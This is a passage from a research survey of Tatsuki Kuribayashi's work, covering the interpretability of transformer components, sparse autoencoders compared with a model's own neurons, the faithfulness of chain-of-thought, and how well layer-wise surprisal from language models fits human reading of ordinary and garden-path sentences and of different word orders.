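where $z$ is the normalized and scaled final vector. The second term is the same in every context, so it gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty. The team found that in both BERT and GPT-2 these bonuses go largely to frequent words. Weakening the bias in GPT-2 made its text more diverse, in some settings without making it worse.

That left the feed-forward network, which follows attention in every layer and holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters. It processes each word's vector separately, but it can still affect how words influence each other. After attention, each vector is already a mixture of several words, and the network can strengthen one word's contribution and weaken another's.

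Measuring this is harder because the network contains a non-linear function $g$, so $g(a+b)$ generally differs from $g(a)+g(b)$. For example, suppose $g$ turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs 3 and −1, the output is $g(2)=2$, but applying $g$ to each input separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) solved this problem with integrated gradients, an existing method that increases all the inputs together from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way. In the example, it attributes 3 to the first input and −1 to the second, which add up to the correct output of 2.

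The team applied this to 13 models and compared the maps of word-to-word influence before and after each component. The feed-forward networks changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, where 0 means that the ranking of influences stays the same. The pairs they strengthened most were often pieces of one word or parts of a fixed expression. How often two words occur together in Wikipedia correlated only weakly with this strengthening (0.06 to 0.14). The categories are preliminary, because one author labelled the pairs by hand, 50 per layer.

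The residual connection and normalization then cancel much of this change. In most layers, the residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output, and normalization shrinks the few dimensions in which that output is unusually large. Those dimensions carry most of the feed-forward effect. When the team ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalization shrinks most, the average effect dropped by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost vanished in GPT-2, at 0.02.

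### What lengths leave out

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other out, even though each has a large norm. Kobayashi and colleagues partly address this problem. To combine several heads, they add a word's vectors before measuring the length of the sum, so opposing heads cancel. The context-mixing ratio likewise adds the vectors from all the other words before measuring length. But a map with one number per word can still show large contributions from two words that cancel each other out.

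A contribution can also be large in one layer but make no difference to the model's final output because later components remove it, as in the feed-forward results. Gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, are an obvious alternative. Kobayashi and colleagues objected that gradients have the same weakness as attention weights, because if $b = \sum ka$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $k$ regardless of the size of $a$. That is a fair criticism of plain gradients, but it does not show that norms predict what the output would do. Testing that requires changing something inside the model and running it again. Later work by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, which Kobayashi and colleagues cite, did find that refined attention maps tend to identify the inputs behind a prediction better than gradient methods do.

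### Are a model's own neurons good enough?

By 2023 many interpretability researchers had moved from studying attention to asking what concepts a model represents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because models store more concepts than they have neurons. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or feature, stands for one concept.

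Mengyu Ye of Tohoku University led a study that asked whether this extra network is worth the trouble. Ye had already worked with Kuribayashi on how language models handle negation in step-by-step reasoning. For *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) started from an observation that Mor Geva and colleagues had made in 2021. A feed-forward network already has the form of a dictionary:

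$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i + b, \qquad a_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i + b_i)$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input $x$, and a value $v_i$, the vector it then adds to the output. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but its keys and values come from separate training that rewards having few active features. Kuribayashi first proposed the comparison, specifically between the feed-forward network with only its most active neurons switched on and a transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained to imitate the whole feed-forward step.

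The team ran SAEBench, a set of standard tests, on several models. These are the scores for a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, including a control with random weights.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original output recovered | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Splitting of one concept over many features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
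| Predicting properties of a text from a few features | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of features | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Separating concepts that tend to occur together | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that the methods are about equally interpretable, since most differences are smaller than the variation between test settings. The control weakens this conclusion because random weights score nearly as well as the trained neurons on two of the tests, so those tests are of little use for comparing the methods. The sparse autoencoder is clearly better at separating concepts, though the team found this test unstable. The ten most active neurons nearly match the autoencoder on automatic descriptions but account for only 16% of the layer's output.

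One author also inspected 50 random features per method, without knowing which method each came from, by looking at the ten texts that activated each feature most.

| Source of features | Concepts | Surface patterns | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 11 | 16 | 23 |

The neurons did about as well as the sparse autoencoder, but most features of both remained hard to interpret. The transcoder's features were easier to interpret, mainly because they picked up surface patterns such as particular words or punctuation.

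The methods scored similarly but often found different features. Of the transcoder's 16,384 feature vectors, 66% had no close counterpart among the 9,216 neurons, and only 3.2% had a near-identical one. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder breaks neurons down into simpler parts or produces features that the model does not use. The second possibility is a concern because other researchers had obtained readable features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a random transformer.

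Ye and colleagues recommended comparing any new method of finding features with a baseline that uses the model's own neurons. Studying the neurons directly requires no second network, which saves computation and avoids features that are artifacts of that network.

### When a model works out its answer

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps may not show how the model got its answer, because it might compute the answer as soon as it has read the question and then write steps that lead there. Keito Kudo of Tohoku University led a study of this problem with Yoichi Aoki, Kuribayashi, Inui and others. They first posted it as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024).

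They used small arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. A problem might define A as 2 + 3 and B as A + 1, with B as the required answer. Because every intermediate value is known, the team could look for it inside the model at each point in the text, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a value from the model's internal vectors. If a probe can predict B before the model has written any steps, the model has already computed B. The problems used to test the probes shared no expressions with those used to train them, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing the value of each expression.

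A successful probe shows that a value is present, but the model may not be using it. Norms have much the same limitation. Kudo and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, which involves copying internal vectors from a run on one problem into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied vectors matter for the answer.

The nine models computed the intermediate results and the final answer as they wrote the steps, and had not yet computed the answer when they finished reading the problem. The patching experiments also showed a bias towards recent text. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), describes the written steps as faithful reflections of the internal computation.

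That is good evidence for problems of this kind, where a model has no basis for favouring one answer before it does the sums. It may not apply to questions about politics or medicine, where a model may lean towards an answer from the start. Probes can also miss a value that the model stores in a form too complicated for a linear classifier to detect.

"Faithful" can also mean different things. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the written steps never mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the steps, and warned against relying on such tests alone. Written steps can therefore be part of the computation and still omit something that influenced the answer. Kudo's experiments test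 only whether the steps are part of the computation, because their arithmetic problems contain no hints.

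## At MBZUAI: inner layers, word order and a new research group (2023–2026)

Kuribayashi moved to MBZUAI in April 2023 as a postdoc under the NLP professor Timothy Baldwin. He became an assistant professor in August 2025 and that autumn started a research group, Processing and Acquisition of Language in Machines and Mind (PALM). He also holds visiting posts at Tohoku University, the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

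The group studies how and why AI and humans process and acquire language differently, how language models reason, and what NLP and linguistics can offer each other. Junlin Li, who models how readers' eyes move across a text, joined as a postdoc in February 2026. On his page *For Prospective Students*, Kuribayashi invited applications from NLP students interested in language and from linguists or cognitive scientists who want to use NLP. He advised anyone who wanted broad training in linguistics to study it elsewhere and then collaborate with him. He could fund few postdocs and took no interns. In July 2026 the group announced five accepted papers, including the two on difficult sentences described below.

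### Predictions from inner layers

Kuribayashi's earlier reading studies calculated surprisal from a model's last layer, where large models fit human reading worse than small ones. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) looked at the layers before the last.

They used the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the prediction head directly to the vector $h_l$ from any layer $l$, which is possible because the vectors have the same length in every layer:

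$$p_l(w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U\big)_w$$

The matrix $W_U$ gives each word $w$ a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The team used these probabilities to compute each word's surprisal at that layer.

An inner layer may store information in a form that does not suit the prediction head. The team therefore also used a variant called the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a linear transformation specific to that layer. Its developers train this transformation to reproduce the model's own final predictions. They use no human data, so the training can't fit the lens to human readers.

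The team compared 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, against 17 sets of human measurements (they give the number as 15 in the text but list 17 in the results). These included self-paced reading, gaze duration and two slower measures, the Maze task and the N400. The Maze task measures how long people take to choose the plausible next word from two candidates. The N400 is a change in electrical brain activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, whereas readers' eyes typically move on after about 200.

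The table shows the psychometric predictive power of logit-lens surprisal, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the models. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Texts and measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
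| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.49 | 17.75 | 17.41 | 15.13 | 10.44 |
| UCL corpus, gaze duration | 22.62 | 26.24 | 25.12 | 15.55 | 5.02 |
| UCL corpus, N400 | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
| Federmeier and colleagues' sentences, N400 | 0.85 | 3.31 | 9.87 | 23.22 | 27.72 |

Natural Stories gives the clearest comparison, because people read the same texts in both tasks. Early layers predict self-paced reading times best, and late layers predict Maze times best. The team found the same general division between fast and slow measures when they analysed all the data together and when they used only words at the ends of sentences and clauses.

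The division does not always follow timing, though. On the UCL corpus, the N400 fits the first layers best with the logit lens but the last layers best with the tuned lens. The time readers spend on a word when they return to it is a slow measure, but on the same corpus it fits the first fifth of layers far better than the last (241.76 against 3.97). Kuribayashi and colleagues limited their claim to the four established measures.

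When they compared models by their best layer instead of their last one, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better. The main exception was the Maze task on Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse. In a test of five multilingual models on gaze durations in 13 languages, an inner layer beat the last one in about 85% of cases, but larger models still fit the data worse in several languages. The team suggested that multilingual models may process other languages partly through English in their middle layers, which would make those layers a poor match for readers of the other languages.

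Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers is close to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. In later layers, surprisal moves towards that of OPT-66B, their most accurate model, which uses the whole context. Switching from the last layer to the best one reduced the prediction error most on long and rare words. These results agree with both the 2022 study on shortened contexts and Oh's account of rare words, so they do not settle whether early layers resemble a reader because of limited memory or word frequency. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also connects a good fit to reading times with predictions that resemble those from short word sequences, but it compares Pythia models of different sizes and stages of training.

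Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores gives large models an advantage, because they have more layers to choose from. The team partly addressed this by counting how many inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same model family. On the Dundee Corpus, 73–82% did in GPT-2 XL and the larger OPT models, so the result there does not depend on a single layer. In the Pythia models, the share ranged from 0% to 73%.

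Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) ran a stricter test in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, using 12 newer models and people reading English as a second language. They chose a layer using 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth. The chosen inner layer generally still beat the last layer, but the gain was small. For readers with smaller vocabularies, the layers that best predicted first-pass gaze duration tended to be slightly deeper, possibly because these readers rely more on context to work out words.

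Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, gave a different reason to doubt that larger models are more human-like. Some earlier studies had predicted reading times or brain scans from a model's entire vectors and found that larger models did better. But larger models have longer vectors, and a statistical model with more predictors can fit data more easily. Lin and colleagues therefore compared trained Pythia models with untrained copies of the same size. Larger untrained copies also did better on most datasets. The improvement from training shrank as models grew, significantly in 14 of 20 tests, and fell to zero on three of the five datasets.

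This does not directly contradict the inner-layer result, because surprisal is a single number per word in a model of any size. Kuribayashi and colleagues had warned that vector length could distort comparisons between models. But Lin's result weakens any general argument that larger models have more human-like representations. In October 2026, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* still concluded from the wider literature that using ever larger models to explain human reading is questionable.

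### Difficult sentences

Most of this research uses newspaper articles and stories, in which most sentences are easy to read. A garden-path sentence such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" is harder. Most readers first take "fed" as the main verb, then reach "remained" and have to reread the sentence as saying that someone fed the lamb to the girl. They have less trouble with "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm".

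Surprisal theory can in principle explain the slowdown. Suppose a reader gives the correct analysis a probability of 1/100 just before "remained", and the word is possible only under that analysis. The word's probability is then 100 times lower than in the clear version, which adds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of surprisal. But because the scale is logarithmic, a slowdown ten times as large would need 66 extra bits. Readers would have to give the correct analysis a probability of about $10^{-20}$, even though they do eventually find it.

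The slowdown is large, and in 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues found that language models' surprisal predicts only about a tenth to a thirtieth of it. Many researchers concluded that readers must do something more than update their expectations, such as going back and rebuilding the sentence's structure.

In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (2026), Kuribayashi, Oseki, Alex Warstadt and Ethan Wilcox tested whether the right layer would close the gap. Wilcox had led the earlier studies of reading in English and in 13 languages, and Warstadt, of the University of California San Diego, studies how language models learn grammar. The study covered 19 models and five difficult constructions. Every layer still underestimated the slowdown, but later layers generally fit better, the opposite of the result for ordinary reading. The reversal is plausible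 if difficult sentences force people to use more of the context, as the Maze task seems to do.

Another possibility is that ordinary language models assign the wrong probabilities. Ryo Yoshida of the University of Tokyo led a study of this, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026), with Oseki and Kuribayashi as joint corresponding authors. The team further trained three sizes of GPT-2 on garden-path sentences, using people's reading times.

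In each training step, the team first estimated how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, using words away from the point where the reader has to reinterpret the sentence. They then adjusted the model so that surprisal, converted to time at that rate, better predicted the reading times of all the words. Training could otherwise inflate the predicted slowdown by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words, which raises the estimated time per bit, so the team penalized changes in the rate.

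They tested each model on sentence pairs left out of its training. The ambiguous verbs and the words around the point of revision were different from those in the training pairs. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 small predicted one word after that point.

| Garden-path sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 7% | 73% |
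| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 15% | 73% |

The models' learning generalized beyond the constructions they were trained on. After training only on sentences of the first type, GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for the second type, up from 9.6. All three models also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary texts, but they lost some accuracy in predicting words. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, while its score on a grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%.

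The team tested whether the same method could make a model fit any reading difficulty by trying one that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked", where they must connect the verb to a noun further back, than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The best model captured only 22% of this effect, and training mostly made predictions for ordinary texts worse. Yoshida and colleagues did not know whether these limits would remain with more training data.

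The result shows that a model's probabilities can account for most of the slowdown, but not that people have such probabilities, because the model learned from the same kind of slowdown it was meant to explain. If researchers may train a model in any way they like until its surprisal fits, no reading experiment can refute surprisal theory.

Yoshida and colleagues proposed two ways to make surprisal theory testable. Researchers could restrict which models count, for example to those trained only on natural text in amounts a person might encounter. Or they could have the theory claim that the brain actually holds several analyses of a sentence at once, with different probabilities, and look for evidence of this. This version of the theory would directly conflict with the older explanation, because readers who already had the correct analysis in mind would not need to build it afterwards.

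### Word order across languages

At MBZUAI Kuribayashi also returned to word order, this time to ask why some orders are more common than others across the world's languages. Languages that put the verb after its object, like Japanese, usually also put words like "from" after the noun (*Tōkyō kara*, "from Tokyo"), while languages that put the verb before its object, like English, usually put such words before the noun. Linguists call these tendencies word-order universals, though most have exceptions.

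Real languages differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of word order, so in 2021 Jennifer White and Ryan Cotterell created 64 artificial languages. These had the same grammar and vocabulary except for six two-way choices of order, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. White and Cotterell trained models on each language and compared how well the models predicted it. For both transformers and a common type of recurrent network, how well they predicted a word order did not match how common it is in real languages.

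*Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024) showed that the results depend on the choice of model. Kuribayashi wrote it with Baldwin, Oseki, Yoshida, Ryo Ueda and Ted Briscoe, a professor of NLP at MBZUAI. They tested models with limits or habits that psycholinguists attribute to people, such as a short memory or building sentence structure word by word. These models tended to have lower perplexity on word orders that are common in real languages. This supports the idea that languages favour orders that are easy for a limited mind to predict. The study does not show that the orders arose for that reason, and its artificial languages leave out meaning and most of what people use language for.

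Nadine El-Naggar has since led follow-ups with Kuribayashi and Briscoe. In 2025 they used a richer type of grammar that can also produce languages like Irish, where the subject comes between the verb and the object. Some of their results differed from White and Cotterell's. They then tested models on sentences longer than any in training, and found that models tended to handle these more easily in languages with common word orders. Their 2026 paper, *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, examines how the order of the training examples affects the models.

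Another study, led by Tianyang Xu with Kuribayashi, Oseki, Cotterell and Warstadt, used more realistic material. The team altered the word order of English and Japanese text so that it broke the universals. Models often learned the altered text more slowly, but on some measures they eventually did as well as they did with the original.

### What language models can tell linguists

In his 2024 talk at ETH Zurich, Kuribayashi called the gap between language models and human readers an "AI-human alignment problem". He meant how closely a model resembles human cognition, whereas in AI safety, alignment usually means making a system act as people intend. His web pages contain no statement on AI risk or governance, though he is one of many co-authors of Libra-Leaderboard, which ranks language models by both safety and capability.

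In September 2025 he gave the talk "Do language models give linguistics no evidence at all?" at a workshop of Japan's National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics. Many linguists would say they give none. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made the best-known case for this view in *The New York Times* in 2023, arguing that systems like ChatGPT can learn languages that no human could acquire as easily as real ones. If so, a model's success with English does not help explain why human languages have the form they do. Sceptics also point out that models learn from far more text than any child hears, and that a system can produce the same sentences as a person by entirely different means.

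The word-order studies test the first of these objections. The Japanese version of the 2024 study, which won an outstanding paper award at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, takes its title from the question of which language models end up learning impossible languages, and it found that the answer depends on the model. That weakens any claim about all language models, but it also partly supports the sceptics, because the models that best matched real languages were not the standard ones behind current chatbots.

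In the inner-layer study, Kuribayashi and his co-authors cautioned that surprisal from models not designed to resemble people "will not tell the whole story" of how humans process sentences. They suggested also reading predictions from the inner layers of models that explicitly build grammatical structure.
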